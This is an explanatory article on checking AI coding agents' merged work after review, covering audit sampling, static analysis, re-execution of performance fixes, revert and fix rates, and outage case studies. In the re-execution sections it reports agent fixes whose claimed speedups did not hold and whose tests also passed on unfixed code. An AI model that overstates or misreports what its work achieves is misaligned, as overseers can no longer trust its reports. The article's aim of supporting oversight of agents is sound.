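# Checking AI agents' work after it has been accepted: retrospective audits, staged rollouts, rollback, provenance records and incident tracing

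## What is oversight after the handoff, and why is a review at the handoff not enough?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by editing files or calling other services. The handoff is the moment when its finished work passes to a person, to another agent or straight into a running system. The usual safeguard is a checkpoint review, in which a person or program checks the work at the handoff and accepts or refuses it. Oversight after the handoff is how people watch over work they have already accepted.

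Oversight after the handoff is needed because some faults appear only days or months after a reviewer has approved the work. Software engineers knew about such faults long before agents existed, but agents add to the volume of code changes. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 sets of code changes that five coding agents proposed on GitHub, the large public host of software projects, up to 1 August 2025.

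### The life of one change

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company's agents maintain its billing software and merge 2,000 changes a month. One change, merged on the 3rd, alters how the software rounds invoices. On the 31st, the month-end close fails.

An employee writes a ticket asking for the software to round the tax on each invoice line, so that the printed lines add up to the printed total. An agent edits two files, runs the tests and opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that others review and then merge or reject. The arithmetic is right, the tests pass, and the description matches the code, so the reviewer approves the PR. The project then merges the change, accepting it into the main code. Deployment, when the code starts running for users, happens the same evening, though elsewhere it can come weeks after the merge.

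The reviewer did not see the separate program used to close the books, which still adds up the tax on a whole invoice and rounds once. If an invoice has three lines that each carry 1.234 euros of tax, rounding line by line gives 3 × 1.23 = 3.69 euros, while rounding once turns 3.702 into 3.70. From the 4th onward the company sends out thousands of such invoices, and no customer complains about the one-cent difference. The company's code now has a latent defect, which is a fault in accepted work that has not yet caused a visible failure.

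The first failure comes on the 31st, when the closing program compares the two totals, finds a gap and stops. Detection, the discovery that something in the accepted work is wrong, comes the same day because an accountant is waiting for the figures. The detection delay, the time from accepting the faulty change to discovering the fault, is 28 days.

The next task is attribution, which means finding out which agent, change or step caused the outcome, or who is responsible for that agent. This is hard because the agents have merged roughly 1,800 further changes since the 3rd. Once the engineers find the change responsible, they can write a follow-up fix, which is a later change that corrects the fault, or a revert, which takes the earlier change out of the code. Neither can recall an invoice that a customer has already paid, so for those the company needs a compensating action, a new action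 that offsets an effect it cannot erase, such as a credit note.

### How much review a change gets

The invented company has a careful reviewer, but many real projects have no record that anyone reviewed the agent's work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-authored PRs from the AIDev collection, all in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them, or 61.4%.

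That figure covers only PRs with no review by either a human or a machine. Other papers, including *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), sometimes cite it as the share without human review, but the share with no visible human involvement is larger. Another 7,625 PRs had reviews only from AI agents. The two groups make up 84% of the sample, and the remaining 16% had recorded human involvement.

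Duma and colleagues count a PR as unreviewed if it has no recorded review. That includes PRs that a maintainer read and merged without comment, because they have no way to tell these from PRs that nobody opened. The 61.4% is therefore an upper bound on the share that nobody looked at, and the true share could be well below it. The sample also includes PRs that maintainers rejected or left open, so the figure is not a rate for accepted work. For merged agent PRs alone, the measuring site Amplifying reports that 54.5% had no human reviewer from mid-July to mid-August 2026, based on only 268 PRs.

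Human participation is apparently only slightly less common on agent PRs than on PRs written by people. In repositories that had both kinds, Duma and colleagues found it recorded in 30.1% of agent PRs and 30.8% of human ones, but people participated in different ways. Among PRs that had any review, humans alone had reviewed 25.2% of those written by people and 8.1% of those written by agents. About a quarter of human comments on agent PRs were commands to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human PRs. The remaining comments include one-line approvals like "lgtm" (looks good to me), so they overstate how often people read the code closely.

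However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Thin review therefore depends partly on which changes people read at all. GitHub warns developers in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* that they have probably approved agent-generated code without realising it, because the tests passed and the code looked clean.

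AI reviewers do not obviously fill the gap. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 PRs and looks closely at 98 that were reviewed only by AI tools and closed without being merged. For 12 of the 13 tools, less than 60% of comments were useful on average. The tools may well do better on ordinary PRs, since these 98 all failed.

### Faults that the change itself does not show

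More careful reading would catch more faults, but it would still miss some because the evidence for them is not in the lines under review. Three well-documented outages show how this happens. Microsoft has ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage, and nothing in the accounts of the other two suggests that an agent was involved, but the same mechanisms apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

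Sometimes the event that triggers a fault comes only after the rollout. On 29 May 2025 Google added a feature to Service Control, a part of its cloud that checks requests against quota policies. Google reported that it rolled out the new code region by region and saw no trouble, because the faulty path would run only after a certain kind of policy change and none arrived during the rollout (quoted in Willison, 2025). The code caused no failures for two weeks. On 12 June such a change arrived, the system copied it around the world within seconds, and the servers began to crash.

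The same outage required a rare input. The new policy data contained unintended blank fields, and the code had no error handling for them. Reviewers and testers work with the inputs they can think of, which seldom include one that turns up once in millions of requests. A suspicious reviewer could still have asked what happens when a field is empty, but Google pointed to a different safeguard. In ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the company says it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the feature behind a flag, a switch that lets engineers turn new code on gradually.

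A fault can also come from combining two changes that each look sound alone. The rounding example is one case, and another is the crash that hit Windows machines running CrowdStrike's security software on 19 July 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company had released a new capability in February 2024, and the software on customers' machines expected 20 input fields. The July update provided 21. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that no earlier update had used the 21st field, so the mismatch did no harm for months. CrowdStrike did check the July update before release, but the checking program also assumed 21 inputs. The machines tried to read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed.

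To catch such a fault, a reviewer must know code that the PR does not touch. Reviewers do use such knowledge, but their comments seldom show it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 human review comments on agent PRs named an existing file, function or other item outside the change. The real share is probably higher because Farrag's method misses many references, and a reviewer can also think about the surrounding code without naming it. Still, the result fits the older research that Farrag surveys, in which understanding a change in its context is the reviewer's main difficulty and most review findings concern how readable and maintainable the code is.

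Other faults appear only under real load. In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry traffic for Microsoft 365, its suite of office services, to fix a fault. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes the company's preliminary report, which says the update was released in careful steps over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without impact. On 12 November an automatic switch moved traffic from Teams, the chat service, onto gateways that also served email, when nearly 14% of server capacity happened to be out of service. Under that load, the July code made processes queue for the same locked resource until servers stopped responding. The traffic system sent their load to the healthy servers, which then failed too. Within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers were down. Reading the July code could not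 have reproduced those conditions, and Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, explains in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that the problem gets worse on newer hardware with more processor cores.

These failures are famous, so we can learn little from them about how common such faults are. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide broader evidence of the limits of review at the handoff. They compared merged agent PRs that later needed a fix with those that did not, using four measures available at the time of merging: how long the review took, how many commits (saved steps of work) the PR contained, how much the code changed after the first version, and how many review items it drew. Across the whole sample, the two groups were nearly identical, though the PRs that later needed a fix had gone through slightly less review. Within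 a single repository, however, a PR with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. The comparison covers only data about the review, not what someone reading the code might have noticed. The researchers take their result as a reason both to read the code and to keep monitoring it after the merge.

Companies often respond first by tightening the review before a change is accepted. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after a run of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. AI's role in the outages is disputed. According to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026), Amazon told reporters that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Senior engineers can help catch faults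 caused by the interaction of separate changes, because they are more likely to remember the other program involved, but their experience helps much less when the fault's trigger does not yet exist at the time of review.

### Five ways to keep watching

Five methods take over where the checkpoint ends, each with its own question.

- In a retrospective audit, engineers re-examine a planned selection of accepted changes to find out which faults the reviewers missed.
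- With a canary release, operators run a new version for a small share of users or machines beside the old one, and in a staged rollout they extend it step by step, each time asking whether the new version does worse than the old.
- Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state or version, and the question is whether the company can still get back to where it was.
- A provenance record is a stored account that lets an investigator look up which agent did what, when, on whose authority and with which inputs.
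- Incident tracing starts from a failure and works backwards to ask which change or agent caused it.

Whether a study or a monitor catches a fault depends partly on its observation window, the period after acceptance during which it looks for trouble. Google's fault took 14 days to surface, and the invented rounding fault takes 28. Microsoft's took more than three months, and CrowdStrike's took about five months. A team that watches each change for two weeks would miss the rounding fault, and the 30 days that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues allow would miss Microsoft's.

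### Why most of the evidence comes from code

Software projects keep their history. For the 33,596 PRs in the more popular repositories, Li and colleagues could gather the comments, the reviewers' verdicts, the line-by-line edits and about 325,000 dated events such as merges and closures. In one PR they reproduce, the GitHub Copilot agent takes an assigned issue, submits a patch with a description and answers a reviewer's comment with another commit. Anyone can go back to such a PR a year later and see what happened to the code.

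An agent that answers customers' emails or books payments leaves no public record comparable to a code repository. Its effects are also harder to reverse than a code change, since nobody can unsend a letter. Findings from repositories may therefore not apply well to that work. They may also become outdated for software, because the AIDev collection ends on 1 August 2025 and its agents are more than a year behind the ones that companies now use.

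## How does a retrospective audit of merged agent changes work?

A retrospective audit starts from a list of accepted changes that all seem to be working, whereas an incident investigation starts from a failure. Suppose the billing company from the earlier example runs an audit on the 20th and lists its agents' latest 2,000 changes, about a month's worth. The list includes the rounding change from the 3rd, which will stop the month-end close eleven days after the audit.

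### From the list to the repair

The auditors begin by listing every merged change they can identify as an agent's work. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched public projects for the account names, email addresses and co-author lines that AI coding tools leave in a project's history, so their study left out AI-written code without such marks. For each change, the auditors need the code just before and just after the merge, the description that came with the change and the current version of the code.

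Few teams can reread 2,000 changes, so the auditors choose a sample. They reread each sampled change, run automated checks on it or test whether it works as described. They have evidence that the reviewer lacked, because the code has been running for a while and other programs have used its output. For the rounding change, an auditor could run the closing program on the invoices sent since the 4th and find the one-cent gaps well before the accountant does.

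A second person then tries to confirm each suspected fault by reproducing it, checking that the change introduced it, and checking that no later change has already removed it. This step matters most when an automated tool flagged the fault. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers checked 99 problems that their tools had flagged and judged 85.9% of them real and the rest false alarms.

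The last step is repair, which may take a follow-up fix or a revert, plus credit notes for the invoices already sent. The auditors should also search for the same mistake elsewhere, since an agent that got the rounding wrong in one file may have done so in another. They should still count a fault that someone has already fixed, because the reviewer let it through.

### How many changes to examine

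Let p be the share of changes that are bad, and let s be the chance that an auditor who looks at a bad change spots the fault. A randomly chosen change then produces a finding with probability ps. The chance that n such changes all come back clean is (1 − ps)ⁿ. The auditors want a sample large enough that, if the share of bad changes really is p, a completely clean result has only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives:

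n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

With p = 1% and an auditor who never misses a fault (s = 1), the formula gives 298.1, so the sample needs 299 changes. If the auditor spots only half the faults (s = 0.5), the sample needs 598. When ps is small, n ≈ 3/(ps) is close enough.

The formula assumes an endless list of changes. If the list has exactly 2,000 changes and 20 are bad, an auditor who recognizes every bad change needs to examine 277 rather than 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only two are bad, the auditor needs to examine 1,553 for the same chance.

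The auditors' detection rate, s, is hard to know. The company can estimate it by mixing in changes whose faults it already knows about, shown to the auditors as they stood on the day of the merge. If the auditors spot 12 of 20 such faults, the best estimate of s is 0.6, and the audit needs to cover 498 changes. With only 20 trials, though, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.36, in which case the audit would need to cover 831. The estimate is probably also too high, because known faults tend to be the easier ones to spot.

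If a perfect auditor examines 299 randomly chosen changes and finds no faults, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its changes are bad. But 1% of 2,000 is 20 changes, and 1,701 changes remain unaudited. A random sample of 299 had only a 15% chance of including the rounding change. A clean sample therefore limits how common faults can be, but any particular unaudited change is still as likely to be faulty as the overall rate implies.

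If the auditors overestimate s, that limit will be too low. Suppose they assume that they spot half of all faults, and they examine 598 changes without finding any. They will conclude that the fault rate is below 1%. If they actually spot one fault in five, the same result only supports a limit of 2.5%.

When the sample contains faults, the auditors can estimate the fault rate directly. Six confirmed faults in 299 changes is a rate of about 2%, but if the auditors catch only half of the faults, a better estimate is 4%.

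### Which changes to examine

A purely random sample is the simplest way to measure how good the accepted work is, but most of the effort goes to harmless changes. A risk-weighted sample includes riskier kinds of change more often. Suppose 200 of the company's 2,000 changes touch invoices or payments. The auditors could examine 150 of those and 149 of the remaining 1,800, for the same total effort as before. The rounding change now has a 75% chance of selection.

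The auditors have to correct the fault rate at the end because the sample contains a disproportionate share of risky changes. Suppose they find six faults among the payment changes and two among the others. The raw rate is 8 in 299, or 2.7%, which is too high for the whole list. Each payment change had a 75% chance of selection, so the six faults found there represent about 8 in the whole list. Each of the other changes had about an 8% chance, so the two faults found there represent about 24. The estimate for the whole list is therefore 32 faults, or 1.6%.

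Auditors draw a triggered sample after a fault is found. They include every change merged by the same agent, or by the same version of its underlying model, because whatever caused the first mistake may have caused others. The table compares the three designs for the billing company, assuming that one model version wrote 400 of the 2,000 changes.

| Sample | Changes examined | Chance of including the rounding change | Fault rate for all 2,000 changes |
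|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 299 | 15% | Direct estimate |
| Risk-weighted | 299 | 75% | Estimate after correcting for the weights |
| Triggered by a fault in one model version | 400 | 100% if that version wrote it, otherwise 0% | No estimate |

Risk weights need evidence about which changes go wrong, and the best-supported predictor is the size of the change. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 merged bug-fix PRs that five agents wrote for Python projects. They used SonarQube, which checks source code against a list of rules without running it, on the code before and after each merge. In 190 of the PRs (16%), the merge added at least one new problem.

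Codex averaged 0.5 new problems per PR and Cursor averaged 8.3. Most of the gap went away when Cynthia and colleagues divided the number of problems by the number of changed lines, and the remaining differences between agents were not statistically significant. Cursor stayed somewhat higher, but it had only 40 PRs in the sample, and one of them accounts for 233 of its 331 problems. Claude Code had just 15 PRs. Based on these numbers, a company has little reason to audit one brand of agent more closely than another, and better reason to audit large changes.

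However, if problems per line are roughly constant, larger changes take longer to read in proportion to the problems they contain. Weighting by size then finds more faults per change but about as many per hour of reading. It is more useful when each change takes a fixed effort to check regardless of length, such as when an old version of the software must be built to run it. Within a single project, the number of commits in a PR may predict faults better than size does, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a strong link between that number and later fixes.

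Speed of acceptance is another candidate. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 agent PRs meant to make software faster. In 306 cases, the person who ran the agent also merged its work, and 209 of those merges came within an hour. Of these fast merges, 97% have no written human comment. One is a 19-line fix for wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, which its owner merged four minutes after opening it. The fix was meant to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. But the new code checks a stored value that it never fills in, so the library still recomputes the data every time it draws decoded audio.

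A single example cannot show that fast merges are worse on average, but it suggests that they are the changes most likely to have had no careful review before the audit.

### Checking the code before and after each commit

An audit of thousands of changes usually needs an automated first pass, commonly static analysis, which searches source code for known bad patterns without running it. Scanning a whole project finds old problems along with new ones, so Liu and colleagues ran the same tools on the code just before and just after each AI-authored commit and compared the results.

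When a commit inserts ten lines at the top of a file, every old problem below them moves down ten lines and looks new in a comparison of the two versions. The researchers therefore matched problems across versions when they involved the same rule, the same message, and the same or a nearby line. They attributed an unmatched problem in the later version to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

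They applied this to about 302,600 commits from five AI coding tools in 6,299 GitHub projects, and counted 484,366 issues that the commits introduced. Only 9.1% of the commits added any issues, and those that did added 17.5 on average. It makes sense to sample commits rather than individual issues, because one messy commit can otherwise fill much of the sample.

Code smells make up 89.3% of the issues that Liu and colleagues counted. A code smell is a pattern that makes code harder to understand or maintain without making it fail, such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% of the issues are correctness problems, which can make a program crash or misbehave, and 4.7% concern security. Cynthia and colleagues found almost the same share of code smells, 89%, using a different tool on a different set of changes.

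The correctness problems are in 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total. By the sampling formula, an auditor who never missed a problem would have to examine 548 random commits for a 95% chance of finding one of these. This is a good reason to have a program make the first pass, provided that it can detect the pattern.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. This share hardly depends on age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 19.4% and 28.2% for the next two age groups, and 22.8% for issues more than nine months old. The groups come from different months and projects, so the comparison is rough. Still, if developers worked steadily through the backlog, a far smaller share of the oldest issues should remain than of the newest. The issues that disappear seem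 to do so early, while the rest stay.

A surviving smell is a pattern flagged by the tool that is still in the code. Developers may not have noticed it, and it may never cause trouble. Some smells are deliberate. For example, a developer may leave an argument unused so that a function matches others like it. An issue's disappearance doesn't show that anyone meant to fix it, because the study counts an issue as resolved when someone deletes or rewrites the whole file. The 22.7% figure therefore probably understates how much would remain without such rewrites. The researchers' manual check also found that the method had wrongly labelled about 15% of issues as surviving or gone.

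How quickly an issue is removed is a poor guide to how much it matters. In Stirling-PDF, a popular tool for editing PDF files, a maintainer removed an unused variable one day after Claude added it. In firecrawl, a tool that collects text from websites, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable and would fail whenever it ran. That fault stayed for 42 days, probably because developers run tools that flag unused variables immediately, while a crash in rarely used code goes unnoticed until someone runs that code.

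The study does not compare AI-written code with human-written code, because the researchers saw no reliable way to find commits made without AI help. It therefore cannot show that agents leave more problems behind than people do, and older research found that code smells also persist for a long time in human-written code. The AI-authored commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). But they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

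Static analysis would not have caught the rounding change. No general rule forbids rounding each line, and a before-and-after comparison of only the changed lines would miss the conflict with the closing program. Liu and colleagues' hand check covered only issues that the tools had flagged, so it measures false alarms but not how many such faults the tools miss, and s in the sampling formula remains unknown.

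### Running the change again

Auditors can also use re-execution, which means running the old and new versions side by side to see whether the change has the intended effect. This suits performance fixes well because their claims are measurable. Qi and colleagues tried it on 30 merged fixes.

The researchers chose the 30 fixes for feasibility from 216 merged fixes that had also changed a test. Each had to build with the tools at hand and run without a network, a database, a graphics processor or a user interface. For each fix, they built the code from before and after the change and ran the same operation on both versions at three input sizes. The sizes ranged from the one in the fix's own test up to the size mentioned in its claim or the largest that was practical. Each version ran 12 times at each size, and the runs alternated between versions so that a temporary slowdown of the machine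 would affect both alike.

A fix passed if the new version was at least 5% faster at the largest size, the difference was statistically clear, and the speedup was in line with any figure claimed in the PR. Of the 30 fixes, 18 passed. Three were faster, but by less than the PR claimed. Six did not reach the 5% threshold, and three were slower than the code they replaced.

The 30 fixes were not a random sample, and even if they had been, nine failures would only place the true failure rate between about 15% and 49%. Qi and colleagues warn that the failure rate among all merged fixes may be lower, because the sample favored fixes that were easy to rebuild. Those fixes tend to be small, and small gains disappear easily.

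The tests that came with the fixes would not have exposed the failures. The researchers were able to run a fix's own tests on the old, unfixed code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those the tests also passed on the old code. A test that passes with or without the fix cannot show that the fix works, or reveal that someone has later undone it. Only two of the 30 fixes came with tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow. In four cases the tests failed on the merged code.

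For example, a fix for rsbuild, a tool that packages web applications, added a test that requires the software to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code did that in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the software could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

Running a change's new tests against the old code is one of the simplest checks an auditor can make, and it also works for ordinary bug fixes. A test written for a bug should fail on code that still has the bug. If it passes, the reviewer accepted the fix without evidence from that test, although the fix may still be right.

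Qi and colleagues also generated new tests for the changed lines, ran them on both versions and recorded every input that produced a different output. They found differences in 24 of the 30 fixes. The difference was intended or harmless in ten fixes, but the other 14 changed the software's behavior in ways that their descriptions did not mention. In ten of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle.

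A fix to java-util, a library of helpers for Java programs, replaced a one-by-one search with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new search was 4.8 times faster on 600 entries but 9% slower on the four entries in the PR's test. It also failed to find an entry when entries had been added in descending order, a fault the project later corrected. Another fix made a program fail as soon as a user registered a 32nd type of component. A reviewer can easily miss this limit when reading the code, and no test in the PR registered close to that many types.

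These findings concern what the code does, so they are closer to the rounding fault than anything static analysis produced. But comparing two versions shows only that they differ, and someone has to decide which behaviour is right. In the rounding change, the new version did exactly what the ticket asked. To find the fault, the auditor would also have to run the closing program, and would first have to know that it depends on the invoices.

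An AI agent can do some of this work. Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus agent 23 performance fixes that reported a measurement but that maintainers had rejected. The agent re-tested them without being told of the rejections and confirmed the claimed gain in six cases. But it had to invent a test workload for 16 of the 23, and an unrepresentative workload can make a good fix look useless. Auditors who delegate the re-test should therefore check the workload before they trust the result.

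### An audit of everything one author wrote

Software developers have carried out at least one large triggered audit in public, though it examined work by people rather than AI agents. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately faulty patches, or proposed changes, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to study whether reviewers would notice. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021) reproduces a timeline that dates the first patch to 4 August.

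In April 2021 the university sent more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, announced a ban on its contributions and called for a review of all its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board took charge and published its report on 5 May, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The audit began amid suspicion of sabotage, but LWN reports that the board had already said on 22 April that the latest patches appeared to be in good faith. The audit continued after that statement.

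Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports the board's counts from the developers' re-examination of 435 accepted commits. The developers judged 349 commits correct and 39 incorrect and still in need of a fix. Ordinary work on the kernel had already fixed another 25, and the remaining 22 fell into smaller categories. At least 64 commits, or 15%, were therefore faulty when they were accepted.

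TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the buggy code reached the main kernel. This can only refer to the deliberately faulty patches. The 39 commits were honest mistakes that reviewers had let through, so they are more relevant to agents than the sabotage that prompted the search.

A developer who posts as tytso explains in a comment under LWN's notice that Kroah-Hartman first prepared patches to revert the university's commits, and other developers then reviewed each one. He dropped the revert if the original commit was valid; otherwise the revert stayed, and where necessary someone added a correct fix for the original problem. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, counts 37 reverts in the set that Kroah-Hartman eventually submitted. Sharma also gives a total of just over 150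 university patches, but the board's figure of 435 is better because it comes from the people who did the review.

Other LWN readers disagreed about whether this was cautious enough. One argued that a project should protect its users by reverting everything suspicious at once, then restore each change only after clearing it. Another replied that nobody can blindly revert 400 patches. The result favours the slower approach in this case, since a blanket revert would have removed 349 correct changes along with the bad ones. Reverting first could be better for a small number of recent changes that little other code depends on.

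The Linux Technical Advisory Board's list omitted four patches that a visiting student had sent from a private Gmail account. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) described the findings as comprehensive apart from these patches. A company that audits an agent's work faces the same problem if some of the agent's changes went in under an employee's name.

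The audit also had no comparison group. Without a similar review of 435 commits by other contributors, nobody can say whether 15% is unusually bad or normal for the kernel. When a company audits one model version's changes after a fault, it should therefore have the auditors also review some changes by other versions and by people, ideally without telling them which are which. Otherwise it may blame that version for faults that are just as common in other changes.

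The effort was considerable. A reader commenting under LWN's notice put the number of developers thanked in the report at 85, or about five commits each. A company whose agents merge 2,000 changes a month doesn't have that many developers to call on, so its triggered audits will depend on an automated first pass or a sample of the suspect changes.

### Auditing the same code again

An audit can become worth repeating when the code around an accepted change has since been modified. The CrowdStrike outage came from an update that was processed by older code written for fewer inputs, and an audit of that older code before the update existed might have found few problems. Teams can limit the work by re-auditing only those changes whose surrounding code has been modified since the last audit.

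The auditor may also have improved, which matters most when the auditor is an AI model and a better one comes out. Suppose 20 of 2,000 changes are bad, and a model that spots half of all faults examines every change and finds ten. A newer model that spots 80% should find eight of the remaining ten, if its chance of spotting a fault doesn't depend on whether the first model missed it. A random sample can also be smaller, because the number of changes that must be checked without finding a fault, to conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%, falls from 598 to 373.

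Eight is probably optimistic. The first model missed the ten remaining faults, so they are harder to find than average, and a second model trained on similar data may miss them too. Before paying for a full second audit, a company can test the new model on a mix of sound changes and changes with known faults that the old model missed, and count how many of the faulty ones it catches.

False alarms limit how often it is worth repeating the audit. Suppose the new model wrongly flags 2% of sound changes. In a second pass over the 2,000 changes, it would raise about 40 false alarms alongside the eight real faults, and people would have to investigate them all. The first audit's notes can reduce this work, because a developer who has already explained why a strange-looking line is correct should not have to explain it again for every new model.

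## Do merged agent changes need more repair than human ones?

A company can audit its agents' changes to estimate how many are faulty, but the audit won't show whether people would have done better. Researchers have tried to find out by following merged changes in public projects and comparing what later happened to agents' code and people's code. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

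### AIDev and its human comparison group

Most of this research uses AIDev, the collection of 932,791 agent PRs mentioned earlier. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) break the total down by agent in *Will It Survive?*. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 of the PRs, or 87%. GitHub Copilot opened 50,447, Cursor 32,941, Devin 29,744 and Claude Code 5,137. AIDev's creators identified the agents from traces such as account names and branch names, so some of the labels are wrong.

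The collection also includes 6,618 PRs by people, which researchers use for comparison. Only 816 projects contain PRs by both agents and people, and those projects hold 9,797 of the agent PRs. A comparison within the same projects can therefore use only about 1% of the collection.

The agent PRs date from December 2024 to July 2025, so studies based on AIDev leave later models untested.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

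In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) tracked 26,283 merged PRs from AIDev for 90 days each to see whether they were reverted. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were too close to the human rate to distinguish from it. Because about three-quarters of the agent PRs came from Codex, the combined rate for all five agents works out at about 7.7%, below the human rate.

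Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 30 days and found them more often for agent merges (3.68%, 74 of 2,012) than for human merges (2.34%, 95 of 4,063). The two studies also rank the agents differently. In a larger set of agent merges, with no human comparison, Codex had the highest fix rate of the five agents at 5.5%, while Devin's was 3.7%.

Both results could be right, because a fix and a revert are different events. Developers might fix Codex's mistakes but revert Devin's. However, the two studies also use very different methods to link a later change to an earlier one.

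For each merged PR, Kraishan searched GitHub for every commit made over the next 90 days to the file that the PR had changed most. Kraishan counted the PR as reverted if any of those commits had a message that looked like a revert, but does not describe checking whether the commit undid that particular PR.

As described, the measure can count reverts of other people's work. Suppose the billing company's agent edits the invoice file on the 3rd, an employee edits it on the 10th, and someone reverts the employee's edit on the 12th. The agent's PR would count as reverted, and so would every other PR from the previous 90 days that had mainly changed that file. Kraishan notes that the measure also misses removals when someone rewrites the code without saying so in the message.

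Takerngsaksiri and colleagues began with a similarly loose link and then checked it. For each merged PR, they listed later PRs that were labeled as fixes in AIDev, were merged within 30 days, and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that nearly every PR touches, such as changelogs. Two of the researchers read 50 of the resulting pairs to judge whether the later PR fixed the specific change that the earlier one had made, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. A researcher rechecked 60 pairs that the model had called fixes and confirmed 54.

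This check removed most of the candidates. In the larger set of 4,505 agent merges, 22.9% had a later fix PR that touched the same file, but only 4.5% had one that fixed the merge itself. The proportion may differ for reverts, but a shared file is weak evidence that one change repairs another, and Kraishan's rates may be far too high for both agents and people.

If the excess were the same for everyone, the comparison between agents could still hold. However, Kraishan's human and agent PRs come from partly different projects. The human PRs come from 810 projects, which contain 9,750 agent PRs, while the revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756 merged PRs. At least 8,000 of those must therefore come from projects with no human PRs in the comparison. Developers in such projects may seldom use reverts and may instead ask the agent for another change. Low activity is a less likely explanation,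 since files Codex changed received slightly more later commits than files people changed.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human merges within the same projects. The odds of a fix, meaning the number of merges that needed one divided by the number that did not, were 74 to 1,938 for agents and 95 to 3,968 for people, a ratio of 1.59. When the researchers compared the two groups separately within each of 218 projects and combined the results, the ratio was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Agents needed about 1.3 more fixes per 100 merges than people did. For both groups, half of the fixes found within 30 days came in the first week.

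This ratio mainly describes Codex and Devin. The researchers had to stop at 28 June 2025 to observe agents and people over the same months, and that cutoff left only four merges by Cursor and no verified fix for Copilot.

They also miss some repairs. If the billing company fixes its rounding problem by editing the closing program, the search doesn't find the fix, because it shares no file with the original change. The search also misses fixes made after 30 days. These gaps affect both agents' and people's changes, so both rates are too low, but the ratio between them may not change.

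The true ratio may be lower than 1.62 because of another gap in the data. AIDev contains only a sample of the PRs that people opened in these projects, and the researchers searched for fixes only within AIDev, so they missed any fix that a person made outside the sample. People make most of the fixes to merged human PRs, so the search probably missed more repairs to human work than to agent work.

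### How long merged code lasts

Other researchers measure how long merged code stays unchanged, partly because of a report by GitClear, a company that analyzes code histories. GitClear found that, as AI assistants spread, developers were revising or reverting a growing share of code within two weeks of writing it. If agents' code is disposable in this sense, later commits should change it sooner than they change human code.

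The usual method for such questions is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. A line of code's lifetime starts when the project merges it and ends when a later commit changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends. Researchers call these lines censored, because they know only that the lines lasted at least that long.

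Suppose a study follows 100 lines. In the first month, commits change 10 of them, so 90% survive. Another 30 lines are only a month old when the study ends, which leaves 60 to watch in the second month. Commits change 6 of those, so 90% survive that month. The estimated chance that a line lasts two months is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Counting 16 changed lines out of 100 would give 84%, which is too high because it treats the 30 lines nobody watched in the second month as if they had survived it.

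Researchers compare two groups using a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line changes on a given day if it has survived until then. If commits change 10 in every 10,000 surviving human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they change 8 in every 10,000 surviving agent lines, so the agents' code lasts longer. A ratio above 1 means that it changes sooner. Some changes are not repairs, because developers also edit sound code to add features.

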